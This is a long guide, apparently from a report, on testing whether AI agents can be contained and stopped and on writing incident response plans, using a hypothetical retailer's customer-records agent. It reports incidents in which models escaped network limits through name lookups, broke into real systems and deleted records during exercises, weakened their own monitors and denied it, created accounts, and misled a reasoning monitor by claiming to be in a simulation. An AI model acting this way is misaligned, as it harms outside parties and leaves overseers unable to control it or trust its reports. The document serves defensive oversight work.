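Even when review is mandatory, a colleague can approve a change without checking it. In a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells code-checking software, 96% did not trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it, according to TechTarget. Deadlines are one likely reason. AWS staff were also under pressure to use the tools, since the company reportedly wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding every week, according to Jacobs in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*.

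An investigator can often tell from timestamps that an approval was a formality. The approval may come after the agent's first action, or two minutes after a 40-page test report arrived. Document systems log who opened a file, so the investigator may be able to show that the approver never read the results. Copied text is another sign, especially if it includes the previous model's version number.

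A long run of approvals without a refusal is only weak evidence that the approver isn't checking requests, because teams may fix problems before they ask. If they do, there should be earlier drafts, questions from the approver or added conditions. Investigators should ask for the drafts in any case. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that someone at Amazon deleted a reference to "GenAI-assisted changes" from an internal document before a meeting about the March outages, and that the Financial Times obtained both versions. Editing a draft is normal, and the first version may have been wrong, but a company that can't explain the edit will find it hard to rely on the final text.

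### Whether approval slows useful work

*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026), from Kiro's own team, partly answers engineers' objection that approval gates remove the speed that made an agent worth having. It describes an agent that investigates faults in the service behind Kiro. After an alarm at 2:33 one Sunday morning, the agent produced a diagnosis in under 14 minutes, and the engineer on call only had to choose what to do. Of the agent's tool calls, 96.9% only read information, so requiring approval for the rest would interrupt about one call in 32.

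Somarouthu works on the product, and diagnosis is an unusually favourable case because it is mostly reading. At the retailer, two of the three tool calls for each customer either change a record or send an email, so requiring approval for both would return most of the clerks' old work to them.

Whether an action needs prior approval therefore has to depend on the harm it could do. The May guidance from six cyber agencies keeps human approval for high-impact actions, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*. Amazon's retail business similarly added "controlled friction" for 90 days to changes in about 335 critical systems after its March outages, according to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*. An address change that staff can reverse for 90 days can go through at once, with a check the next day. Deleting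 a live environment is rare and may be permanent, so it can wait ten minutes for a colleague's approval.

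## Testing whether an agent can be contained and stopped

On 30 October the hypothetical retailer's operations director refused to let the customer-records agent start because nobody had tested whether it could be stopped. Staff ran the stop test four days later to find out whether the agent could reach anything outside its limits and how much it could still change after someone decided to halt it.

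An agent acts through a network connection, credentials, tools and a running process, and it may leave jobs in a queue or hand them to other agents. Monitoring is supposed to detect when any of this goes wrong. Each of these layers, including monitoring, needs its own test, because a stop that works in one can leave another open. There is no standard set of tests. ExecutiveGov reported that participants in NIST's May workshop listed credential revocation and permission-based containment among the areas that need more attention.

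### Network isolation

An engineer works inside the agent's environment, under the agent's own account, and tries to contact a test server that the retailer owns but has left off the network allowlist. The engineer tries web requests, email, software downloads and name lookups, which turn a web address into a numerical one. Name lookups are included because an OpenAI agent used them to reach an outside chatbot from a training run on 20 September 2026. The engineer also contacts one permitted address to confirm that the connection works.

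The test passes only if the outside server's log shows that nothing arrived. An error message inside the environment is weaker evidence, because a request can get out even if no useful answer comes back. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, OpenAI found after the September incident that, when handling alerts, it had sometimes taken an agent's failure to get the information it wanted as a sign that the agent had not got out, even though the agent had sent requests to outside services.

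The check takes a few minutes and would probably have prevented four incidents at Anthropic. Anthropic (2026) describes seven runs in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. One outside partner had built all the exercises. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In TechRadar, Mitiga's executive attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner, so both sides have good reason to run the check.

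In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target, and deleted records. An unreleased research model abandoned its attack when it realised the target was real, but when Anthropic re-ran it from points in the record of that run, it usually continued the attack. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

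Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, then concluded that the models were also at fault. The models tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and in re-runs Mythos 5 stopped only when researchers made the evidence unambiguous. Better training may make models more careful, but Anthropic believes working isolation would have prevented the incidents anyway, and a deployer can test isolation much more easily than a model's judgement.

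Searching for the incidents afterwards took far more work than checking the connection would have. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in July and found three incidents. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026) reports that this search missed some runs that also had internet access, so a fourth incident, from January, was found only in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no other incidents as serious.

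### Access that somebody chose to give

An isolation test would not have helped the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), because AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also notes this difference. The agents needed to download tools, and AISI wanted to measure what the models could do with a human attacker's freedom. The exercise tested seven models in 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unauthorised actions across the ten runs that went out of bounds. Nine of those ten runs involved Mythos 5, which AISI had run 43 times.

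AISI had judged open access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reassess the risk quickly enough as models improved. Nobody had specifically told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. That explains only part of the behaviour, since agents also did things they were not permitted to do in some runs where they had what they needed.

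To test the scope of access, staff write a list of what the task requires, then confirm that the agent can do those things and nothing else. For example, downloading a tool only requires reading from a website, so an attempt to post a message or open an account there should fail. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations and is now adding them to its cyber exercises, where internet access will need a justification. It will also check that each task has a permitted solution.

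OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier in July, Anthropic's barrier was missing, and AISI had chosen not to use one. A Mondaq analysis for company lawyers warns that treating these as the same failure will lead to the wrong remedy. For example, a company that responds to AISI's report by testing whether its own sandbox can be breached could still be giving its agents far more access than they need.

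### Credentials and tools

Revoking a credential doesn't always end its use. Some systems check a token's signature and expiry time but don't check with the issuer whether it has been revoked. Others check a login only when a connection opens, so existing connections keep working.

To measure the delay, the retailer's staff have the harness change a dummy customer's phone number every ten seconds. They revoke the database token and note the last change the database accepts. They also try to renew the old token and open a new connection with it. The retailer had assumed revocation would take five minutes. On 3 November the changes continued for 58 minutes, because the harness had renewed its hourly token two minutes before the test and the database accepted that token until it expired.

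The IT department rewrote the procedure so that it also disables the agent's database account and closes open connections. In the retest, the last change came just under five minutes after the order, and the administrator had spent most of that time logging in. Mitiga's executive recommends credentials that are short-lived and revocable. The retailer's token had been short-lived, but in practice nobody could revoke it.

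Staff must also look for access the agent obtained for itself. In AISI's exercise, one agent left public instructions for reusing accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. After a stop, a fresh copy of the agent should start with only the access listed in its permission record.

Withdrawing a single tool can fail if the harness only removes it from the list the model sees. The model may still request the tool because its earlier requests remain in the conversation. To test for this, the engineer resends a recorded request after the withdrawal. The harness should refuse the request, pause the task and alert the owner. No other tool should be able to produce the same effect as the withdrawn one.

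### Processes, queues and other agents

Ending an agent's process may not stop it, because many server platforms restart a program that ends unexpectedly, and another copy may be running elsewhere. The retailer starts three copies, ends them all and waits longer than the platform's restart delay. It then checks the model supplier's record of requests, because an unlisted copy would still be calling the model. A similar check might have helped OpenAI in July, when it found another version of the model family running six days after staff had reported the shutdown complete.

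Work can also continue after the process that requested it has stopped. Confirmation emails wait in a queue, and a scheduled job may run overnight under a different login. The test puts ten dummy emails in the queue and schedules a harmless job for a few minutes later. If the agent has permission to start subagents, the test also includes one. After the stop, none of this work should take effect. Staff should hold the queue instead of emptying it, because its contents are evidence and some messages may be legitimate.

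The Opus 4.6 case is a reason to also give an agent a way to end its own task. The retailer can test this by asking the agent to change the address of a customer who doesn't exist and checking that the run ends with a message to a member of staff. This option can't replace an outside stop mechanism, because it works only if the model uses it.

### The OpenAI run that did not stop automatically

In the September incident, OpenAI expected the run to stop automatically, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's own report. The run didn't stop, which caused confusion about whether it should have. Somebody ended it manually about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) is less exact. Its headline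 adds that the "kill switch failed", which could give the impression that the agent carried on after someone had ordered it to stop.

That account doesn't show the agent ignoring a person's order or a manual stop failing, and it doesn't explain why the automatic stop failed. The alert might not have met the threshold for a stop, or the command might never have reached the run. A drill could distinguish between these causes by triggering a real alert on a harmless run and following the command from the monitor to the process. The remedy for the staff's confusion is to tell reviewers in advance which alerts should end a run, so they can end it themselves if the software doesn't.

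Detecting the agent's access to the outside service took less time than stopping the agent. The monitoring raised an alert about 15 minutes after the agent reached the service, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Mediafax. OpenAI then found other cases in which agents had reached outside services through name lookups, and its monitors had not rated all of them as severely as it expected. OpenAI's safety case, the argument that the run was safe enough, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The incident disproved the first assumption, and the later findings weaken the second.

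OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and attacked the system again. This was the second such pause. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. OpenAI has now added blocking controls at two independent layers, either of which should be enough on its own. But its August remedies had already called for two layers of network control around high-risk agents, so having two layers is weak evidence of containment until someone has tested each with the other switched off.

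### Monitors

Staff test a monitor by setting it off. The retailer creates a canary, a dummy customer whose record no legitimate request would touch, and an engineer changes that record using the agent's login. Staff time the test until the duty manager acknowledges the alert, because an unread alert doesn't lead to a response.

Staff then switch off the monitor, which should make the agent pause, because the federal practices call for shutdown policies that cover monitor outages and tampering, according to The Vanguard USA. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents twice weakened their own monitoring in October, so a system that the agent can't change has to trigger the pause.

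Past incidents are useful for testing monitors. Anthropic checked whether its newer monitors would have caught its models' break-ins. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably. But a monitor that reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's statements that it was in a simulation led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring.

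The federal practices advise operators to assume that a monitored model's output may contain an attack on the monitor, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026). The Mythos 5 result suggests that a monitor can be misled even without a deliberate attack. At least one monitor should therefore judge only what the agent did.

The retailer's results, which are invented, could look like this:

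| Layer | Passes if | Result on 3 November | Evidence kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Nothing reaches the outside test server | Passed, 14 attempts | Outside server's log; the allowlist as it stood |
| Credentials | The database accepts no change more than five minutes after the order | Failed at 58 minutes; passed on retest | Token service and database logs, with matching clocks |
| Tools | The harness refuses a withdrawn tool and pauses the task | Passed | The resent request and the refusal |
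| Process | No copy calls the model for 30 minutes | Passed | Supplier's record of requests |
| Queued work | No email leaves and no scheduled job runs | Failed, three emails left; passed once the procedure held the queue | Queue contents before and after; mail server log |
| Monitors | The duty manager acknowledges within four minutes; the agent pauses if the monitor is off | Passed, in 3 minutes 40 seconds | Paging log; time of the pause |

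### Stopping by degrees

Staff may hesitate to use a stop mechanism if their only choice is to shut everything down. The retailer's procedure has six steps, from the mildest to the most severe:

1. Withdraw one tool, such as the one that changes records.
2. Make the agent's database login read-only.
3. Refuse new requests, but let the agent finish the current one.
4. Pause the process and keep its memory intact.
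5. Revoke every credential.
6. End every copy and hold the queue.

(Who may order each step is a matter for the response plan.)

An abrupt stop can cause harm by leaving work half done. If the retailer's agent stops after changing an address but before emailing the customer, a fraudster's change could go unnoticed. A database can group several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do, but it can't include an email in the group. The retailer therefore keeps a record, outside the agent, of which tasks have started and finished. To test the record, staff end the agent's process at 20 random moments. The test passes if every interrupted task is complete, reversed or on a list for the clerks to finish.

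*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate scheme, developed at the bank Barclays. It gives the example of a trading agent that stops after one trade and never makes the hedge, a second trade that would have offset the risk of the first. The scheme has four levels of containment: staff can monitor the agent more closely and add human checks on risky decisions; let it finish its current task but block new plans; restrict its tools; or move it to an isolated environment where the tools return realistic but fake results. Restricting an agent may also mean revoking its subagents' permissions. MI9 reserves termination for critical violations that the other measures fail to contain.

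In a test on 1,033 scenarios, MI9 detected 99.8% of violations but blocked only about 58% of attempts as they happened. A deployer should therefore ask a vendor for both figures. Language models wrote the scenarios, produced the agents' logs and judged the results, so neither figure shows how MI9 would perform with a live agent. The MI9 team acknowledges that MI9 still needs validation in live use.

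MI9's priorities may not suit every deployer. The component that checks sequences of actions lets some violations through to avoid halting legitimate work, which makes sense where a false alarm could leave a trade half finished. At the retailer, a false alarm only leaves clerks a few addresses to change by hand, so the duty manager should pause the agent first and investigate afterwards. If an agent is deleting customer records, staff should go straight to the fifth step instead of working through the steps in order. MI9's fake environment is also risky because it depends on the kind of isolation that Anthropic wrongly believed it had.

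Staff may have to keep the agent restricted for some time. In slides presented at NIST's workshop, In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, recommends having a short-term containment plan before any AI system goes live, because finding the cause of a failure can take weeks. While the agent is restricted, the retailer's staff would have to make address changes manually, which would take about 17 hours a week, so the retailer should decide in advance who would do this work.

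### How much changes before a stop takes effect

The damage from a runaway agent depends on how fast it acts and how long it takes to stop:

*Records changed = changes per minute × (minutes to detect + minutes to decide + minutes to take effect)*

Suppose the retailer's agent starts overwriting addresses at 30 a minute. The duty manager sees the alert after 4 minutes and takes 11 minutes to decide on a stop, which takes effect 5 minutes later. In those 20 minutes the agent changes 600 records. If the revoked token instead stays valid for 60 minutes after the decision, the agent runs for 75 minutes and changes 2,250 records.

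Breaking the time into parts shows which delays are most worth reducing. Cutting the decision from 11 minutes to 2 would prevent changes to 270 records, while fixing the token would prevent changes to 1,650. The longest delay may differ in other circumstances. If the duty manager takes 90 minutes to respond on a Saturday night, the agent changes 2,970 records even with the token fixed. The formula also assumes a single copy of the agent working at a steady speed. Five copies would change five times as many records.

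*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, proposes time to contain as one of seven security metrics that an organisation can calculate from the record of an agent's steps. That record may end when the agent stops, so the retailer should also use its database and mail logs. Otherwise it would miss emails that left the queue afterwards.

Recent incidents suggest that 20 minutes is optimistic. OpenAI's September run continued for about 168 minutes after the agent reached the outside service. At the retailer's rate of 30 changes a minute, an agent could alter about 5,000 records in that time. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the alert, but the unauthorised actions had started three days earlier, and general security monitoring detected them only afterwards. OpenAI's newer targets allow 30 minutes to notify staff and another 30 to establish whether the alert is false,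 during which an agent working at the retailer's rate could make 1,800 changes.

### When people are too slow

To work out how long it has to stop an agent, an organisation can divide the loss it can tolerate by the agent's speed. Suppose the retailer's clerks could correct 100 wrong addresses before the next morning's parcels leave. At 30 changes a minute, the agent reaches 100 in 3 minutes 20 seconds, before the duty manager has seen the alert, so a faster decision wouldn't help. Participants in NIST's workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

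The retailer's best protection is the limit of 60 requests a day already in the agent's deployment approval. If the database enforces that limit as a cap on record changes, the agent can damage at most 60 records a day, however long people take to stop it. To test the cap, an engineer makes 60 changes to dummy customer records and checks that the database refuses the sixty-first. The engineer also checks that it still refuses after the harness restarts, because a restart might reset a counter kept there.

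Some actions do all their damage at once, such as the deletion of PocketOS's database, which took nine seconds. Responding faster hardly helps in these cases, so the organisation has to prevent the action or be able to restore what was lost.

An organisation can rely on a backup only after restoring data from it. To test its backup, the retailer's staff copy the database, overwrite 600 addresses in the copy and restore the old ones. Partway through, a colleague makes 20 legitimate changes. The test passes if all 600 addresses return to their earlier values and the 20 changes survive. Staff keep a before-and-after comparison of the data and record how long the work took. If restoration takes nine hours and the parcels leave in six, the retailer also needs a way to hold the parcels. Restoring the database won't recall emails already sent.

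### What repeated drills prove

A few clean drills, like a few clean replays after an incident, give little evidence of how often a failure would occur. If the stop mechanism fails in a fraction *p* of attempts, the chance that *n* independent drills all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 14%, the chance that all 20 of 20 drills are clean is still about 5%. After 20 clean drills, the retailer can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is no higher than about 14%.

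| Clean drills in a row | Failure rate still compatible with them, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | up to 95% |
| 5 | up to 45% |
| 20 | up to 14% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% |

According to the Technology Policy Institute, the argument in a Princeton filing to NIST was that agents in critical infrastructure need to be 99.9% to 99.999% reliable. An operator might reasonably want a stop mechanism to be at least as reliable as the agent it stops. Demonstrating 99.9% reliability through drills alone would take about 3,000 drills without a failure, and demonstrating 99.999% would take about 300,000.

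At one drill a quarter, even 59 drills would take nearly 15 years. It is more practical to test the software and the staff separately. A script can revoke a dummy login every night and record how long the login keeps working, which produces 59 results in two months. Staff can rehearse only a few times a year, so there will always be little evidence of how the duty manager would respond on a Saturday night.

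A single failure in 20 drills raises the upper limit from 14% to about 22%. If staff find the cause and fix it, the count starts again, because the earlier results came from the old mechanism. The failed drill may still be the most useful of the 20. The retailer, for example, learned more from its 58-minute token than it would have from another clean result.

The statistics also depend on drills resembling real incidents. Twenty drills on weekday afternoons, with the same administrator and an idle agent, mostly test one set of conditions. In a real incident, the administrator may be asleep and the agent may be overloading the server that staff need to stop it, as OpenAI's agents overloaded Artifactory in July. Anthropic had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality, so its pre-release testing did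 not predict the break-ins.

A live model may behave differently in a drill if it believes the drill is a simulation. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulated environment, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs and two newer models did so in about 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world. Testing a disabled database account avoids this problem because the database rejects requests whatever the model believes. Staff can make other drills more realistic by holding some without warning, at night, while the agent is busy and the usual administrator is absent.

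## Writing and rehearsing the incident response plan

Many organisations already have response plans for cyberattacks, but these are written for break-ins. Staff look for the way in, isolate the affected machine, change the stolen passwords and restore the service. Adding an agent to the list of systems such a plan covers is easy, but if the hypothetical retailer followed the plan while its own agent was overwriting addresses, staff could spend the first half-hour looking for a break-in that never happened.

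NIST held a workshop on AI incidents on 14 May 2026, with more than 400 participants. Its report on the workshop, NIST IR 8621, warns that response procedures designed for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI, according to MeriTalk. The most specific account of where they break came from one of the speakers, Lambros of the agent security company Zenity. In an abstract in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), Lambros argues that the usual phases of incident response still apply, but that agents expose a weakness in each:

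- Detection. The first signs may be in the model's reasoning. At the retailer, every request arrives under a valid login, so the network traffic looks normal.
- Containment. Staff have to cut back what the agent is authorised to do, since disconnecting one machine may not be enough.
- Recovery. There may be no malicious software to remove. Staff have to repair permissions or instructions, and also produce evidence for whoever oversees the agent.
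- Investigation. The agent may not repeat its behaviour, so investigators depend on what the organisation captured beforehand. For the retailer, that means at least the model version, instructions, settings and inputs.

The plan should assume by default that the organisation's own agent caused the incident and that no attacker is involved. In *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, a talk at the same workshop, Brennen (2026) reported that 95% of 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021 were unintentional. Those cases predate today's agents, but Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in recent cases. TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era* reports that the Gartner analyst Porter expects the pattern to continue, with internal causes accounting for at least 80% of unauthorised AI transactions.

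When an agent is making 30 changes a minute, containment has to begin as soon as staff see that something is wrong. The City of San José's *AI Incident Response Plan*, a template for public agencies, puts detection and analysis before containment and describes the phases as sequential. A responder who took this literally would leave the agent running until the analysis was finished.

### Severity levels and escalation

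Staff can't treat every mistyped postcode as an emergency, so the plan needs severity levels. The levels should depend on what the agent has done and whether it can do more, because nobody will know the cause at first. The retailer's could look like this:

| Level | Example | Immediate action | Who hears about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | The agent mistypes an address that a customer asked it to change | A clerk corrects it. Three in a week suspend the agent | The owner, in a weekly list |
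| Near-miss | The agent asks to delete a customer and the database refuses | The duty manager suspends the agent | The owner, the next working day |
| Serious | The agent changes records of customers who did not write in, or its logs stop for an hour | The duty manager disables its accounts and pauses every copy | The owner and the IT engineer on call, at once |
| Critical | Customer data leaves the company, records disappear, or the agent acts after a stop | As above, and staff end every copy as soon as they safely can | The operations director and the head of data protection too, at once |

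Missing logs count as serious even if nothing else looks wrong, because without them staff can't tell what the agent is doing. If staff can't decide between two severity levels, they should choose the higher one and lower it later.

Developers of the most capable models have to decide when an incident is too serious to handle alone. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) studied this for the research organisation RAND in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. They define loss of control as human oversight failing to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. They found no consistent approach to escalation in developers' published safety frameworks, and no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response.

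They recommend that developers write well-defined escalation protocols and test them in regular exercises. OpenAI's decision on 27 June 2026 supports this recommendation. The on-call staff understood much of what the agents were doing, but apparently no rule required them to stop the run or tell senior leaders. OpenAI's later rule about pausing within 30 minutes gives its staff a threshold, but does not settle when a government should treat an incident as an emergency.

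*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes different responses for accidents and for systems that deliberately resist control. For accidents, it recommends circuit-breakers, which are automatic measures that act immediately and reset quickly, like a trading halt on a stock exchange. A system that resists would adapt to each measure, so the paper recommends a planned series of increasingly severe steps.

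The proposal concerns catastrophes that might require shutting down data centres or power supplies, and nobody has tried it at that scale. Its main difficulty also applies to small incidents, because the first responder doesn't know what kind of incident it is. A circuit-breaker is still the better first step, since it needs no diagnosis. The retailer's cap of 60 changes a day already acts as one.

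### Who may stop the agent

In the retailer's plan, the duty manager may use any of the stop mechanism's six steps without asking anyone, and any clerk may pause the agent. Only the operations director, Janet Oakes, may approve a restart. This makes stopping the agent much easier than restarting it, which suits an agent whose work can wait. A needless one-day stop gives the clerks about three hours and twenty minutes of extra work, but when a stop is justified, each minute sooner it happens could prevent 30 wrong changes.

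The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), uses a different arrangement. Its sample matrix makes an incident commander accountable for taking a model offline and has an engineer do it, after consulting legal and compliance staff. Consultation makes sense if thousands of customers depend on the model, but it could take hours on a Saturday night. The framework tells organisations to adapt the matrix, and the retailer should remove the consultation step.

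Stopping too much can also do harm. In its *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that fixed responses may cause excessive downtime. It classifies AI systems by how well staff can observe and control them. Where staff can control a system but can't observe it, they tend to overreact because they can't find the cause. The retailer can tolerate an unnecessary stop, but a hospital whose agent schedules urgent scans may not be able to. The plan should therefore state, for each agent, whether a needless stop or a late one would do more damage, so that the duty manager doesn't have to work it out during an incident.

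### The first hour

For a serious or critical incident, the retailer's instructions fit on one page:

1. The duty manager runs a script that disables the agent's database and mail accounts, closes their connections and pauses every copy of the process.
2. The engineer on call holds the mail queue and scheduled jobs, and pauses any other agent that uses the same model or harness.
3. The engineer checks the database log, the mail log and the model supplier's record of requests for anything that happened after the stop.
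4. The engineer copies the paused process's memory and the contents of the queue, then ends the process.
5. The dispatch supervisor holds parcels for every address the agent has changed since its first wrong action.
6. The duty manager phones the owner and the head of data protection, who works out which reporting deadlines apply.
7. The clerks take over new requests.

The formal reports come late in this list because a plan made up mostly of notification deadlines would leave the agent running. Organisations should not assume that "reporting mandates substitute for response capability", as the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) puts it. The forum is funded by AI developers, which have an interest in lighter reporting rules, but the point is sound.

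### Stopping at once or saving evidence first

Ending a process erases anything that exists only in its memory, which investigators call volatile evidence. For an agent, this could include the latest exchanges between the harness and the model, temporary files and requests that have not yet run. The engineer may need ten minutes to copy this evidence. If the agent could still write to the database during that time, the organisation would lose another 300 records.

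The retailer can usually avoid this choice by disabling the agent's accounts and pausing its process instead of ending it. The agent can then do no more damage, and the engineer has time to make the copy. One script should both disable the accounts and pause the process, because an agent that loses its login may look for another, as PocketOS's did.

If staff can't pause the agent, perhaps because a supplier hosts it, or if they find that it has obtained credentials that aren't in its permission record, they should end it immediately and accept the loss of evidence. The retailer can keep that loss small by having the harness copy every request and response to a separate log as it happens. An operator that follows the October federal practices on both automatic shutdown and evidence needs a shutdown procedure that saves the evidence first.

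Brennen recommends that a response policy also cover "surveillance vs. interdiction", meaning whether to watch the system or intervene. Security teams sometimes watch a human intruder before responding, because a sudden response could drive the intruder to an entry point the team hasn't found. The retailer has much less reason to wait, because it controls the agent's accounts and can pause every known copy, and anything it would learn by watching should already be in the logs. OpenAI had a better reason to investigate before acting, since its agents had created accounts of their own, but it could have paused the agents and then searched for those accounts.

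### Suppliers, fallback and recovery

According to ExecutiveGov, workshop participants pointed out that suppliers may hold records the retailer needs and may be the only ones able to make a repair. For each supplier, the plan should include a phone number that somebody answers at weekends, the retailer's account number and a pre-written request. The request to the model supplier would be to block the retailer's access key, keep all records since a stated time, and say whether anything about the model changed that week. Somebody should call each number on a Saturday before any incident.

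If the retailer's agent is shut down, clerks do its work by hand, but after a year they may have forgotten how or lost the access they need. The retailer can check by pausing the agent for one day each quarter and having the clerks handle the requests. The pause may also reveal who else depends on the agent. Saul, of Amazon Web Services, pointed out at the workshop that responders may have to choose between killing an agent partway through its work, returning to an earlier model and isolating a source of information that other systems use. They need a list of those systems to choose sensibly.

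For recovery, the plan should name who restores the data, in what order, and who approves the restart. Staff have to remove the cause before they restore the agent's access. Gruetzemacher warns that relaxing containment while the threat remains recreates the conditions that existed before containment, much as OpenAI's restart on 7 July did.

### Letting the agent respond to its own mistakes

People may take 20 minutes to stop an agent, so researchers have tried building the response into the agent itself. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a system of written rules, each naming a tool that triggers it, a condition to check and a remedy. In one example, when the agent runs Python code, it checks whether it has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. If so, it deletes the copy and looks for other exposed files.

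The agent runs this check after each use of the tool. If it finds an incident, it applies the remedy with its own tools and abandons the task. It then writes a rule that blocks similar plans.

Xiao and colleagues tested AIR with three agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5. One wrote and ran code, one did household tasks in a simulation, and one used a web browser. The researchers gave the agents 1,210 risky tasks, many of which the agents refused or failed to complete. The researchers judged by hand whether an incident had occurred and whether the agent had repaired it.

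| Agent | Risky tasks | Incidents | Detected | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 750 | 567 | 542 (96%) | All 122 that could be repaired |
| Household | 250 | 143 | 143 (100%) | 134 (94%) |
| Browser | 210 | 47 | 44 (94%) | 43 (91%) |

On average, detection took 7 to 12 seconds and repair another 11 to 26, much faster than a duty manager could respond. The extra checks made harmless tasks take 40% to 44% longer in the household and browser tests. AIR raised no false alarms in 85 harmless tasks, but the browser agent completed only 8 of its 35.

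The coding result looks better than it is, because repair did not apply in 18 of the 25 categories of coding risk. Nobody can undelete a file, for example, or take back a secret that the agent has posted online. AIR checks for an incident after the action, so it would not have saved PocketOS's database.

The researchers also wrote the rules from the known risks in each set of tasks, while a real deployer has to guess what might go wrong. When GPT-5 wrote the rules from a few examples, detection for the coding agent fell to about 85%. Some of its remedies were impossible, such as restoring a deleted file.

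A more basic limit is that the agent judges its own conduct. This may work for honest mistakes, but two of OpenAI's agents weakened their own monitoring in October, and one of them denied it. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that AIR depends on the quality of the agent's reasoning, and suggest passing uncertain cases to a person. An agent that repairs its own mistakes may also destroy evidence an investigator would want, such as the file that the example rule deletes. The retailer could let its agent stop and report a mistake, but it should leave the repair to staff and keep a stop mechanism that the agent doesn't control.

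### What existing frameworks offer

NIST's general guide to incident response, the basis for most of the other frameworks, covers cybersecurity incidents. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, lists roles that AI can play in an incident: it can be the target, deceive people, or multiply the efforts of an attacker or a defender. The retailer's agent would fit none of these. NIST's proposed work on malfunctions would fit better, but Raunak and Cihon say it focuses on harm to national security and public safety, so an ordinary company may get little from it.

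Three other sets of materials deal specifically with AI:

| Source | Useful for an agent | What a deployer has to add |
|---|---|---|
| CoSAI | A standard layout for playbooks, and a matrix of who decides what | A playbook for an agent that causes harm without an attacker |
| In-Q-Tel | Nine topics for a response policy, and a 60-minute role-play | A scenario in which the AI takes actions |
| CISA | A way to share information about attacks with government and other companies | Its own procedure for stopping an agent |

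CoSAI's layout is the most practical starting point. Each playbook explains how to detect, grade, contain, recover from and communicate about one type of incident. But all six sample playbooks concern attacks, such as poisoned training data and prompt injection. The retailer could keep the layout and write its own playbook for an agent that exceeds its task.

Brennen's nine topics come from a guidebook that In-Q-Tel wrote in 2024. They include who makes decisions during an incident, how staff reproduce and verify it, and who revises the policy afterwards. The topics suit agents because they don't presume an attacker. In the exercise Brennen presented, a data scientist discovers bias in a tool that detects deepfakes. Participants face a hard decision about whether to trust the tool, but they don't have to stop it from doing anything.

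CISA published its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook in January 2025, after two tabletop exercises with companies and other agencies. The playbook is mainly a guide to voluntarily sharing information about attacks, so it would help the retailer much less if the agent had simply misused its own login.

### A tabletop exercise for the customer-records agent

The retailer's exercise takes a little over an hour. The players are the people who would be on duty in a real incident: a weekend duty manager, the engineer on call, the agent's owner and deputy, the head of data protection, the dispatch supervisor and a clerk. Someone who didn't write the plan runs the exercise. Saul also advises organisations to include their machine-learning engineers, who may never have taken part in an incident response. The retailer has none, so it invites the contractor who maintains the harness.

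The scenario takes place on a Saturday. Maintenance on Friday night switched off both the daily cap and the check that matches a sender to a customer record, but only the facilitator knows this. The players receive each item only at its scheduled time.

| Time | Information | Decision | What a poor answer reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18:40 | An alert shows that the agent has changed 120 records in four minutes. It normally changes about 40 a day | Does the duty manager stop it now? | If she wants to phone the operations director first, she doesn't know she has the authority, or doesn't trust it |
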